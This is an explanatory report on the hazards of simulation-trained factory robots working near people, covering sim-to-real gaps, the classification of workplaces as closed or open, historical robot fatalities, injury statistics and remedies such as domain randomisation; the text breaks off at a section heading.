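# Sim-to-real gaps and unforeseen hazards of robots that work near people in factories

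## How factory robots are trained in simulation and kept apart from people

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves parts, tools or materials in a factory. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reported 5 million in operation in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. The familiar kind is an arm bolted to the floor inside a fence. It repeats a movement that an engineer programmed, and people stay outside the fence while it runs, so it hardly matters what the arm would do if somebody stood in its path.

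Two changes are weakening that arrangement. Firms want robots to carry goods across floors that people also use, and engineers increasingly train robots in computer simulation instead of programming each movement. The safety of older robots depended on movements known in advance and a space with nobody in it, and a newer robot may have neither.

### The machines and the fence

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes the main types of industrial robot in a manual for its inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. The articulated arm, which is what most people picture as a robot, has at least three rotary joints and can quickly reach any point in a working space that extends well beyond its base. Mobile robots find their own way to a destination and steer around obstacles without a driver, unlike older guided vehicles, which follow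 a fixed path. An arm mounted on a mobile robot can do a job at one station and then travel to the next.

Humanoids are the newest group. Reuters reports in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that the IFR counts a robot as humanoid if it looks roughly human and operates autonomously in surroundings designed for people, even if it has no legs. About 7,000 were sold in 2025. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data for training AI models, and carmakers' pilots involve a handful or a few dozen robots per company. For now, most robots that share a floor with people are wheeled carriers. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, though not all of them were for factories.

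OSHA calls an application collaborative if its designers intend workers to interact directly with the robot. In all other applications, a physical guard or a sensor keeps people away from the moving machine. Humanoid robots are not always used collaboratively. The business newspaper Mint reports that humanoids from the Oregon firm Agility Robotics work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

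Fences have never protected the programmers and maintenance staff who have to go inside them, sometimes with the power on. Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and repair.

### Programmed motion and learned motion

An engineer typically programs a conventional arm by moving it through a series of positions with a handheld control. The controller stores these positions and plays them back. The arm's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. Even then, OSHA cautions that a complex program may contain movements that run so rarely that workers do not expect them.

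Repetition is also the method's weakness. In *Agility and AI*, a primer by Agility Robotics, which has an obvious interest in promoting the alternative, the engineers recall spending weeks programming a simple movement. They might then have to reprogram it if the lighting, the condition of the floor or the position of an obstacle changed.

A *policy* is the learned program that replaces the stored path. It is usually a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes in sensor readings (joint angles, the tilt of the body, perhaps camera images) and puts out a movement command many times a second. Nobody has written down the path. If a load shifts, the readings change and so does the next command. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* shows how this can affect a bystander. The operator of a fixed arm specifies where the hand should go, and the base stays in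 place. The company wants the same interface for Digit, its legged humanoid, but with the robot taking steps whenever it needs them for reach or balance, so a bystander who knows where Digit's hands are headed still does not know where its feet will land.

Manufacturers call the older robots "deterministic" and the AI-driven ones "probabilistic", according to Mint. These labels are useful but a little imprecise, because many trained networks return the same command every time they receive the same readings. But readings on a busy floor never quite repeat, and engineers have no written rule for predicting the response to a new combination.

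Most robots of this kind are trained by more than one method. Agility Robotics describes three layers of control: a slow one that plans the task, a middle one that handles skills such as gripping a box, and a fast one that keeps the robot upright. Staff teach many of the skills by steering the robot through them with a virtual-reality headset. Trial and error in simulation is used mainly to train the fast layer, because it is easy to score whether a robot stays upright.

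### Training in simulation, step by step

Engineers first give the simulator a model of the robot's dimensions, masses, joints, motors and sensors, along with a floor and any objects the task involves. For each small step of time, the simulator calculates how a command affects the robot and what the sensors would then report. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), states that the simulation should represent every variable that matters to the application. For a robot that works in an aisle, those variables include the people around it.

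Next comes the reward, a number that the simulator awards at each step for doing well or badly. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total,

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, E stands for the average over many runs, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that γ = 0.97 worked well for walking. At that value a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one, so the training is mostly about the next few moments.

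The reward for walking has fewer than ten terms. The robot earns points for matching a commanded speed and direction, for lifting its feet properly and for every step on which it has not fallen. It loses points for extreme joint positions, crossed feet, a leaning torso and jerky commands. None of these terms concerns people, which is reasonable in an experiment on walking. But a policy trained on this reward scores the same whether the robot keeps clear of people or brushes against them, unless an engineer adds people to the simulation and a penalty to the reward.

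The policy then learns by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. At first it moves the virtual robot more or less at random, and the robot falls over. In the walking experiment, a run ends as soon as anything other than a foot touches the ground. The algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that led to higher total rewards become more likely, and another run begins. Training with one robot would take far too long, so the simulator runs thousands of copies in parallel. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was an early demonstration that this cuts training to minutes and still produces a policy usable on a real robot.

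Seo and colleagues cut the training time for a full humanoid to 15 minutes on a single graphics card, partly by reusing data from earlier trials that the standard algorithm discards. They deliberately made the trials hard. The simulator shoved the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the toughest version, and randomly varied properties such as friction and mass (domain randomisation) so that the policy would not depend on one exact set of values. Commercial training can take longer. Agility Robotics reports that Digit's controller went through decades of simulated time in three or four days. Two decades in four days would be about 1,800 simulated days for each real day.

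Transfer to hardware is mechanically the simplest step. Engineers load the finished network onto the robot's computer, and real sensors replace the simulated ones. Agility Robotics says Digit's controller needed no further training at this point. Seo and colleagues put their policies on two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and the G1 completed a dance of more than two minutes and lifted a box.

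The real robot rarely matches the simulated one exactly, and engineers call the differences between the two environments the sim-to-real gap. They watch how the policy performs on the real robot, correct the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues describe repeating this cycle until the policy is reliable, which is their main argument for making training fast. The cycle corrects only the mismatches that appear during testing, a limit that matters when robots work near people.

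Much of the appeal of simulation is that it is cheaper and faster than training on real robots. A robot that learns by failing has to fail thousands of times, and Agility Robotics points out that on hardware each failure could be the crash of an expensive machine. Teaching by demonstration avoids the crashes but takes up human operators' time. Simulation also lets engineers repeat a test exactly, which they can't do in a real factory, and nobody can be hurt by the robot while its policy is still bad.

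That last advantage applies only during training. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by exploiting errors in the simulator, and that transferring such a policy to a real robot may endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. A high simulated score is evidence about the simulated factory, and how far it carries over has to be measured on the real floor.

### An invented robot for the worked examples

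The robot in the worked examples is invented. No manufacturer sells it, and its figures come from no test.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass | 100 kg |
| Build | two arms on a wheeled base |
| Task | carries totes (open plastic boxes of parts) from a rack to an assembly line |
| Surroundings | crosses an aisle used by staff and forklifts |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Deceleration when braking | 3 m/s² |
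| Delay from detection to the start of braking | 0.3 s |

A policy trained in simulation controls the robot's base and arms. The robot's top speed is a brisk walk. If it detects a person while moving at that speed, it continues at full speed for 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage, and they then need another half second to stop it. The robot's mass is plausible, since Mint reports that one two-legged German model weighs 176 pounds (80 kg) and that some humanoids approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

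### The vocabulary of harm

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a tote that could slip from the robot's grippers. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The tote poses little risk over an empty aisle and much more when an assembler is kneeling beneath it.

An *unknown hazard* is one that nobody listed before the robot went to work. It can come from an ordinary task, as in an accident described in the OSHA manual. A service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker. If a plant's hazard list includes the moving arm but not the risk that cleaning a sensor can start it, that risk is an unknown hazard.

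That accident could be traced to a missing precaution. An *emergent hazard* arises from the way people, robots and surroundings interact, with no single part at fault. Suppose the hypothetical robot stops in the aisle for a pedestrian, as it should. A forklift driver steers round it, as drivers do with any obstacle, just as a second pedestrian steps out from behind the robot on that side. The robot worked correctly and the driver and pedestrians acted sensibly, so an engineer who tested only the robot's braking would find nothing to repair.

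A *safe state* is a condition that the robot can enter and stay in without endangering anyone. A fixed arm can usually just stand still when a worker opens the gate of its cell. Finding a safe state is harder for a two-legged robot, which may fall on someone if it loses power.

Finally, a *blocking safeguard* prevents harm by keeping a person out, stopping the robot or rejecting a command. A fence around a welding arm is the clearest example. These safeguards can fail, and a badly placed barrier can create a new hazard. In another of OSHA's cases, a worker got past inadequate perimeter guarding while the robot was running automatically, and the back of the robot pinned the worker against a post that the accident report called a "safety pole".

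### Who decides

In the American scheme that OSHA describes, the robot's manufacturer, integrator and employer share the decisions. The scheme is based on the 2012 edition of the national robot standard, which has since been revised. The manufacturer builds the robot and supplies the information needed to use it safely. The integrator, the firm that installs the robot and connects it to the rest of the plant, must make sure there is a written risk assessment before the robot goes into service. The employer must keep the workplace safe and should check the integrator's work. Some employers install their own robots and take on the integrator's duties as well.

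The assessment depends as much on where the robot stands as on the robot itself. Two identical robots in one plant each need their own assessment, since one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. The manufacturer of the invented robot can vouch for its braking figures, but only someone who knows the aisle can say when forklifts come through.

Learned policies complicate this division of labour, because the behaviour that the integrator assessed can change without any change to the hardware. Agility Robotics looks forward to sending new skills to working robots wirelessly. The OSHA manual calls for a review of the risk assessment after any change to the application, and a new policy seems to be such a change. The manual also recommends comparing checksums, short codes computed from the robot's safety settings, as a quick way for employers to detect changes to those settings.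 If the policy is stored separately from the safety settings, an update could change how the robot moves through the aisle without changing the checksum.

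## Decide whether the workplace is closed or open

Anyone who argues that a robot is safe assumes that certain conditions around it will hold. A plant that runs a welding arm at full speed assumes that nobody is inside the fence. A plant that sends a carrier across a walkway may be assuming that people there will be walking, not kneeling to look for a dropped bolt. Whoever approves the robot needs to know which of these conditions are enforced and which have only been true so far.

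In a *closed setting*, the work area has fixed limits and tasks, and people stay out while the robot moves. In an *open setting*, people, vehicles and goods move around the robot while it works. These terms describe an area at a particular time, so a cell that is closed all morning becomes open when a technician unlocks the gate to clear a jam.

### The list, and what enforces it

The first step is to list the conditions that the safety argument depends on staying fixed: who enters the area, when, and by which route; which objects are in it; the lighting; the floor; and the other machines nearby. Lighting and floor are included because they affect sensor readings and wheel grip. Each entry should be a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "nobody is in the lane while the robot moves." A statement like "the area is secure" is too vague to check.

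The engineers write down what enforces each statement. Sometimes that is a device, such as a fence or an interlock (a switch that cuts the robot's power when the gate opens). Often it is only a rule that people have to remember, or a habit that nobody has broken yet. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, classify chains, ropes, railings and floor markings as warnings because none of them prevents entry. Rules are worth having, but if only a rule keeps people out, the engineers should assume that somebody will sometimes be there.

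Devices need checking too. Can a person get over, under or round the fence? What has to pass in and out during a shift, such as parts, scrap or hoses? Who can restart the robot, and can they see the whole area from the restart button? The answers usually lead to a separate verdict for each area and mode of operation, such as "closed in automatic operation, open during cleaning". A setting is closed only as far as something enforces the items on the list. Engineers have to treat any unenforced item as a variable and cover it in simulation and in tests on the factory floor.

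This is a working list, drawn mostly from what went wrong in the accidents described below. It does not replace the written risk assessment.

### The invented robot in a cell and in the aisle

Suppose the plant first runs its 100 kg robot in a cell, a fenced lane with the tote rack at one end and a hand-over shelf at the other. Staff load the rack and empty the shelf from outside the fence. A year later, the plant wants to remove the fence and let the robot cross the aisle.

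| Taken as fixed | What enforces it in the cell | What enforces it in the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Fence on all sides; nobody is inside while the robot moves | Nothing: assemblers, drivers, visitors and temporary staff all use the aisle |
| When they enter | Interlock cuts the power when the gate opens | Shift times and breaks, which vary |
| By which route | The gate is the only opening large enough for a person | Painted lines |
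| Which objects are present | Openings admit only standard totes; nothing stops a tote from spilling inside | Nothing: pallets, hoses and torn wrapping come and go |
| Lighting | Fixed lamps, no windows | Fixed lamps, plus daylight when the loading door is open |
| Floor | One surface; a cleaning schedule | A cleaning schedule; forklifts bring in water and grit |
| Other machines | None inside the fence | Traffic rules for forklift drivers |

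The cell controls people well and objects less well. If the robot drops a tote, parts will lie on the floor until somebody goes in to collect them, so the plant should plan for that entry as a normal event. In the aisle, no device enforces anything except the lamps, and fresh paint would not make the aisle closed. The plant could install barriers that hold back the forklifts whenever the robot crosses, but anyone on foot could still walk into the aisle.

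The same robot runs the same policy in the cell and in the aisle, and its training reward had no term for people. That omission matters little in the cell as long as the gate stays shut, but it affects every crossing in the aisle.

### When somebody enters a closed cell

The death at the "safety pole" that OSHA mentions happened in July 1984 at a die-casting company in Michigan. A team from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, visited about a month later, and Sanderson and colleagues at NIOSH report on the visit. The robot lifted castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a press, a cycle of 27 steps that took about a minute. Safety rails and an interlocked gate separated it from the operators.

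The interlock covered only one of the ways into the cell. A person could also get in through a 32-inch (81 cm) gap between the gate and the casting machine, through a 19-inch (48 cm) gap between the far end of the rail and the press, or by climbing over or through the rail. The operator, who was 34 and had 15 years' experience, used one of these routes while the robot was running. The only thing keeping him out was a rule taught in the manufacturer's training course, which he had finished three weeks earlier. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, fellow workers had seen him inside the cell before with the robot running and had warned him about it.

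Nobody established why he went in. He had an air hose with him, and several colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal from the floor. The hose was attached outside the cell but could reach the whole floor inside. The investigators concluded that his own behaviour may have been the major factor. That may be right, but it doesn't help much in classifying a workplace. Somebody had to remove the scrap that collected inside the cell, and the layout allowed them to do it without stopping the robot. Asking what passes in and out of the cell would probably have revealed the hose.

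The robot's rear end pinned the worker against a steel post that the plant had installed to limit stray movements of the arm. A later NIOSH alert suggests he assumed the area behind the robot was safe because the arm did not work there. The robot stalled against his chest and kept pressing. The operator at the next workstation could not see the cell and came to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues could not free him with the robot's handheld control, and a manager finally freed him with a control fetched from another robot. He died five days later.

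The company then put up a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. Sanderson and colleagues say this made unauthorised entry "more difficult", and they note that employees sometimes climb over fences. Their description seems more accurate than NIOSH's summary, which says the fence made entry "impossible".

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts how Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, hopped over a safety fence in 1981 to work on a robot. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. Urada then seems to have started the robot by accident, and its arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch it off. The interlock worked as designed, but it could only detect that the fence was open, not that someone had come in another way. The International Labour Organization later cited what appears to be the same accident. According to Reuters'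 *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, it attributed most robot mishaps to human error, but it also wanted designers to protect workers when people or robots stray into each other's area, which would require planning for people to enter.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan death with four in Japan, one of which was probably Urada's. They report that in all five, an experienced worker got past a safeguard to fix a problem he had noticed, and was struck from behind and pushed against other equipment. The investigators acknowledge that five cases are few, but the pattern is still a reason to list the fixed machinery around a robot as well as the moving machinery, because the grinder, planer or post left these men no room to escape.

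Employers sometimes send workers into a closed cell. Robert Williams died in 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan where robotic vehicles fetched parts from tall storage racks. Posch writes that the inventory system had a fault, so Williams was asked to collect parts by hand, and he climbed into a rack while the vehicles were still active. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for half an hour. Because a closed cell is meant to be empty, a plant may have nobody watching it when someone is inside.

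### Areas used in turns, and cells opened for repair

Some plants let people and robots use the same space at different times. The invented robot, for example, might have the aisle to itself at night. The safety argument then depends on the changeover, when the plant must confirm that everyone has left before the robot starts. Two of the Japanese deaths happened at that point. In one, a worker restarted a robot before he was completely clear of it. In the other, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

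To treat the aisle as closed at night, the plant would need locked doors, a check of the whole aisle before each start, and a start button placed where the person pressing it can see the whole aisle. It would also need to know who else has keys, since cleaners and security guards usually do. If the doors have only a sign, the aisle is still an open setting at night, with fewer people in it.

Repairs are harder to fit into the scheme. For traditional robots, Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and lockout, in which workers disconnect the machine and lock the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while they are inside. Lockout works when the repair can be done with the power off, but some repairs end with a test that needs the robot to move. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry based on an OSHA document, describes a death during such a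 test in 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to see whether the problem was fixed. The employee watched three robots complete two cycles without incident, but stepped into one robot's station during the third and was killed when the arm came down.

The adjustment and the test were different settings. Lockout could have protected a person during the adjustment. For the test, the plant needed a place to watch from outside the fence, or a robot slow enough for a person to avoid. Sanderson and colleagues wanted a slow mode for work near a powered robot, but noted that no experiment had determined what speed was safe.

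### A driverless forklift that restarted by itself

The warehouse in Washington State where a man died in December 2015 was an open setting. Driverless forklifts moved pallets of bottled water through an area where people also worked. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the obstacle, then immediately drove on. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would keep the forklift still until somebody reset it.

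*Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) gives the probable sequence of events, based on data that the investigators call preliminary. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, where the sensors registered them as obstacles. The victim, a 45-year-old dock coordinator, seems to have bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull off a strip without pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the area the sensors covered, so once the plastic was gone, they no longer detected an obstacle and the forks came down on him.

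Two entries on the list would have been wrong at this warehouse. Torn wrapping was common on the floor, and other employees said that it frequently set off the alarm. The only safeguards against someone being under the forks at restart were a sentence in a manual and warning signs on the vehicle. Clearing the cause of the stop also ended the stop, as in the OSHA case of the worker who wiped a sensor's reflector.

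Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* that investigators advised employers to write the manufacturer's safety requirements into company procedures, train workers and carry out spot checks. These measures strengthen the rule but don't change the forklift's automatic restart. If the forklift instead stayed still after every obstruction until somebody reset it, the machine itself would enforce the rule. It would also stand idle more often, and needless stops give workers a reason to bypass safeguards.

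### What the injury counts can support

Single investigations explain how an accident happened but not how common its kind is. Three American studies have tried to count.

Layne searched the short descriptions in a federal census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them (78 per cent), a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Twenty-four descriptions mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those gave the type of maintenance, and in 12 it was unjamming, troubleshooting or cleaning a sensor.

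*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe injury reports. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The invented robot has arms on a wheeled base, so the plant should expect both patterns, with fingers at risk at the rack and feet in the aisle. The study calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, since a system that recognises only a whole person could miss a hand.

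The newest and largest count, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), began with 2,399 claims that matched its search terms. Three reviewers read each claim and kept 1,076. Most of the injuries were minor, with 85 per cent of the claims involving only medical care or no more than seven days off work.

| Study | What it counts | Total | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
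|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | US severe-injury accidents, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%); type unclear in 75 |

The Ohio study is the most useful of the three on fences, though the evidence is thin. Reviewers could tell whether the robot was caged in only 486 claims, and in 150 of those it was. So at least one claim in seven involved a caged robot. Another 202 claims involved a robot without power, so switching a machine off does not remove every hazard. The study also labels three-quarters of the claims "collaborative", but that category includes ordinary applications such as welding and material handling, so the label does not show that most of these people were hurt by robots designed for contact with them. As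 for who enters, 98 claims came from temporary-agency workers in manufacturing settings, and Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack safety training and familiarity with the site.

Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues found in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (2012) that entry for maintenance and inspection was the most common cause of robot accidents in Japan. The split was more even in the Swedish figures that Sanderson and colleagues cite, where 15 of 36 accidents happened during repair, programming or setting up, and 14 during normal operation. An official quoted in the Associated Press's *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* counted ten deaths in Japan in nine years, six of them after a robot made an unexpected movement, such as turning left instead of right.

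All three American studies depend on brief accounts by people who were not writing for researchers. Schoonover and colleagues explain that injury databases have had no standard code for robots and contain little detail about how accidents happened. Layne believes that the keyword search missed some deaths, partly because it left out words such as "manipulator". Maintenance appears in the accounts of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that, but the accounts also grew longer over the years, so the rise may only reflect fuller reporting.

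A more serious gap is that nobody recorded how many hours people spent near the robots. It is tempting to read Layne's 34 deaths against 7 as evidence that mobile robots are safer. If people spent Tₛ hours near stationary robots and Tₘ hours near mobile ones, the death rate for mobile robots relative to stationary ones is

(7 / Tₘ) ÷ (34 / Tₛ) ≈ 0.21 × Tₛ / Tₘ.

The two rates are equal if people spent about five times as long near stationary robots as near mobile ones. If the ratio was ten to one, which is possible for a period that ended in 2017, mobile robots were about twice as deadly per hour. The same gap makes the Ohio trend hard to interpret. Yearly claims fell by about half over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards and technology contributed, but they cannot test that without knowing how many robots were running and how many people worked near them.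 Sanderson and colleagues cite a rate of one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but that rate doesn't account for the difference in exposure between a robot behind a fence and a robot in a crowd.

The counts also provide very little information about learned policies. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and Suresh and colleagues point out that the earlier American studies did not examine robot types or operating conditions in detail. A plant that runs a robot with a learned policy in an aisle therefore has no published injury rate to compare with its own. It can at least start its own record by logging how many hours people spend near the robot, how often somebody opens the gate, and what they went in to do.

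## Measure the gap between the simulator and the real robot

Without a published injury rate, a plant has to gather its own evidence about a robot with a learned policy. The easiest evidence to collect comes from the simulator used to train it. If the hypothetical robot succeeds in 98 per cent of a million simulated crossings, the plant still needs to know how closely the simulator matches the real aisle, and how much worse (or occasionally better) the policy performs there.

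### The gaps as formulas

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap mainly into a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The *dynamics gap* concerns how things move. Suppose the real robot is in some state s (its position, speed and load) and gives a command a. The simulator predicts what happens next, and the dynamics gap is the average difference between that prediction and what really happens:

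dynamics gap = E[ D( Pₛ(· | s, a) ‖ Pᵣ(· | s, a) ) ].

P is the set of possible next states with their probabilities, in simulation (s) or in reality (r). D is any chosen measure of how far two such sets differ, and E is the average over the states and commands that occur on the real robot. The *perception gap* makes the same comparison for O, the readings that the sensors might give in a state:

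perception gap = E[ D( Oₛ(· | s) ‖ Oᵣ(· | s) ) ].

The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy π. It compares the expected total reward J in the two worlds:

performance gap = | Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π) |.

Engineers often put success rates in place of rewards.

A small average error can hide large errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose the invented robot brakes from 1.5 m/s. The simulator assumes it slows at 3 m/s², so it predicts a speed of 1.2 m/s after 0.1 seconds of braking. On a damp patch with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the robot can brake at only about 2 m/s², so its real speed is 1.3 m/s. If 2 per cent of braking happens on damp floor and the simulator is perfect elsewhere, the average speed error is only 0.002 m/s, but on the damp patch the robot needs about 56 cm to stop once the brakes engage, instead of the predicted 38 cm.

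The performance gap does not show whether a policy does better in simulation or on the real robot, and it is zero for a policy that fails equally often in both. Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer as making this gap as small as possible, but a plant also needs to know how well the policy performs on the real robot. They also point out that a simulator need not be exact, since a robust policy can work well despite the differences.

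### Where the physics differs

Contact between objects is one of the main sources of error. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a tote in a gripper can stick, slip and come loose within moments. Simulators save computing time by treating contact as a few points, or as a spring with a damper. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that with a soft contact model, a simulated part can slide into place where the real part would jam.

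Contact errors can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single calculation step, with no part of the robot touching it. The simulator had put the can inside the wall of a basket and then flung it out. The robot had placed the can correctly, but the trial counted as a failure.

Most simulators treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid. Real arms bend and vibrate under load, and their joints have some play, so a full, flexible plastic tote held at arm's length may hang lower than the simulator predicts.

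Simulated motors usually respond to commands at once, while real ones lag. Drive electronics and communication links add more delay, and the motor supplier's firmware may filter commands in ways the robot's engineers cannot inspect. At 1.5 m/s, the invented robot travels 15 cm for every tenth of a second of delay that the simulator leaves out.

The force a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which drops when the robot draws a lot of power and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model these effects. A team that tests only in the morning, on a full charge, may never see how the robot lifts at the end of a shift. Wear and heat also change the joints' stiffness, friction and play over time, so any measurement of the gap goes out of date.

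Sensor noise is hard to simulate accurately. Simulators often add independent random errors of a fixed size to each reading, and a policy can learn to cope by averaging readings, because independent errors largely cancel out. Real errors tend to persist across consecutive readings and depend on the surface, the light and the robot's own motion. If glare from a loading door shifts ten readings in the same direction, averaging them does not help. Simulated people are also a source of error, large enough to need a separate study.

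### How a policy comes to exploit an error

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026, *Into My Arms*) trained a humanoid called AIREC entirely in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. The real robot then replayed the learned movements with a 155 cm, 15 kg medical mannequin.

The simulated wheelchair was fixed in position. Some policies pushed against it to help lower the person into the seat, with enough force to tip over a real wheelchair. No one had programmed them to do this. Early random movements would sometimes have pressed on the chair, which gave firm support because it could not move. The simulation did not penalize pushing, so if it helped place the person better, it earned more reward and training reinforced it.

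After the team enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator, the real robot no longer touched the chair. This kept the robot away from the simulator's error but did not make the simulated chair more realistic. The invented robot could pick up the same habit if its rack were bolted down in the simulator but loose on the floor in the plant. Bracing against the rack while pulling out a tote would work every time in simulation, but in the plant it might push the rack towards an assembler.

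A poorly designed reward can also cause such behaviour. In the same study, policies trained with a simpler reward sometimes threw the simulated person towards the wheelchair. That reward measured only how close the person got to the goal, so more accurate physics would not have fixed the problem.

Policies can also exploit simulator errors caused by missing data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural-network simulators trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. The simulators predicted that policies would fall in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes run "in physics", outside the learned simulators. The policies had moved into states far from those in the recordings, where the simulators' errors favoured them. A simulator built from recordings of uneventful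 factory shifts would probably have the same weakness.

AIREC's safety functions also widened the gap. The robot makes an emergency stop if its point of balance leaves a 12 cm square, so the team added that rule to the simulation, with a heavy penalty for breaking it. Limits on joint force and position often triggered other stops while the robot was lowering the mannequin, and the team could not eliminate them. The real motor controller also behaved differently from the simulated one, and the robot had to replay the movements at a third of the training rate. Miller and colleagues report both successes and failures but give no trial counts. The study is good evidence of how exploitation arises, but the robot replayed fixed movements instead of reacting to what it sensed, so the results are a poor guide to how often the policy would work.

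### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Engineers send the robot known commands, record how it moves, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the simulated motion matches. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated contact values from about ten real collisions, then trained a small correction for the remaining error. Policies trained in the improved simulator succeeded twice as often at a repeated pushing task.

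Some values can't be determined from a recording. A tote sliding to rest on a level floor slows at the same rate whether it is full or empty, so you can work out its friction from a video of the slide, but not its mass. Accurate measurements also can't fix a model that leaves out relevant physics. If the simulator models the tote as rigid, the tote won't flex whatever weight it is given. And friction measured on a dry floor will be wrong once the floor is wet.

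**Domain randomisation.** The humanoid walking experiment used this method. If ξ stands for a set of values (friction, mass, delay, lighting) drawn at random from a chosen range, training looks for the policy with the highest average

E[ J(π, ξ) ].

Developers hope the real world will resemble one of the simulated ones. The method has also worked for dexterous handling and drone racing, but it offers no protection outside the chosen range. If the invented robot trains on friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8, it has no training for a damp patch at 0.2. Extending the range to 0.2 may not be enough, since a policy can perform well on average and still do badly under rare conditions within the range.

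Randomisation also leaves out any property that nobody thought to vary. Miller and colleagues randomised positions in their training scenes, but moving a fixed chair to different places does not teach a policy that chairs can tip.

**Rebuilding the real scene.** Software can turn camera images of a workplace into a simulated copy. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a tabletop scene from one recorded demonstration by a real robot. It checks the copy by replaying the recorded commands in it and seeing whether the simulated objects move as the real ones did. *ConCent* (2026) also works from one demonstration, and uses the real contacts in it to keep the policy from exploiting contacts that would never occur in reality.

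The simulated copy has to match the real scene closely. When Sun and colleagues made an object 10 per cent too large or small, or set the table 2 cm too low, success rates on several tasks fell from perfect to zero. Their replay check catches most errors of shape and position, but wrong values for mass and friction barely affect it, so they randomise those values. A copy also shows the scene only as it was when recorded, so a rebuilt aisle contains the pallets that stood there that day.

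In *V-CAGE* (2026), a policy trained on 10 real demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 20 real trials (20 per cent). With 250 simulated demonstrations added, it succeeded in 11 of 20 (55 per cent). With so few trials, the size of the gain is uncertain, though its direction is plausible. Training on simulated and real data together can only correct errors that appear in the real data. To learn how to handle a slipping tote, a policy would need examples of failures and recoveries, which *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the kinds of data that remain scarce.

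**Human correction.** A supervisor watches the real robot and takes over when it makes a mistake, and engineers add the corrected movement to the training data. This can correct errors that nobody modelled, provided the supervisor notices them in time. Miller and colleagues also had an expert operate AIREC by remote control to teach it the lift, but the mannequin slipped faster than the expert could react. A supervisor correcting a policy faces the same limit. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the invented robot has already moved 1.5 m. The method also misses errors that happen when nobody is watching.

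### A paired test

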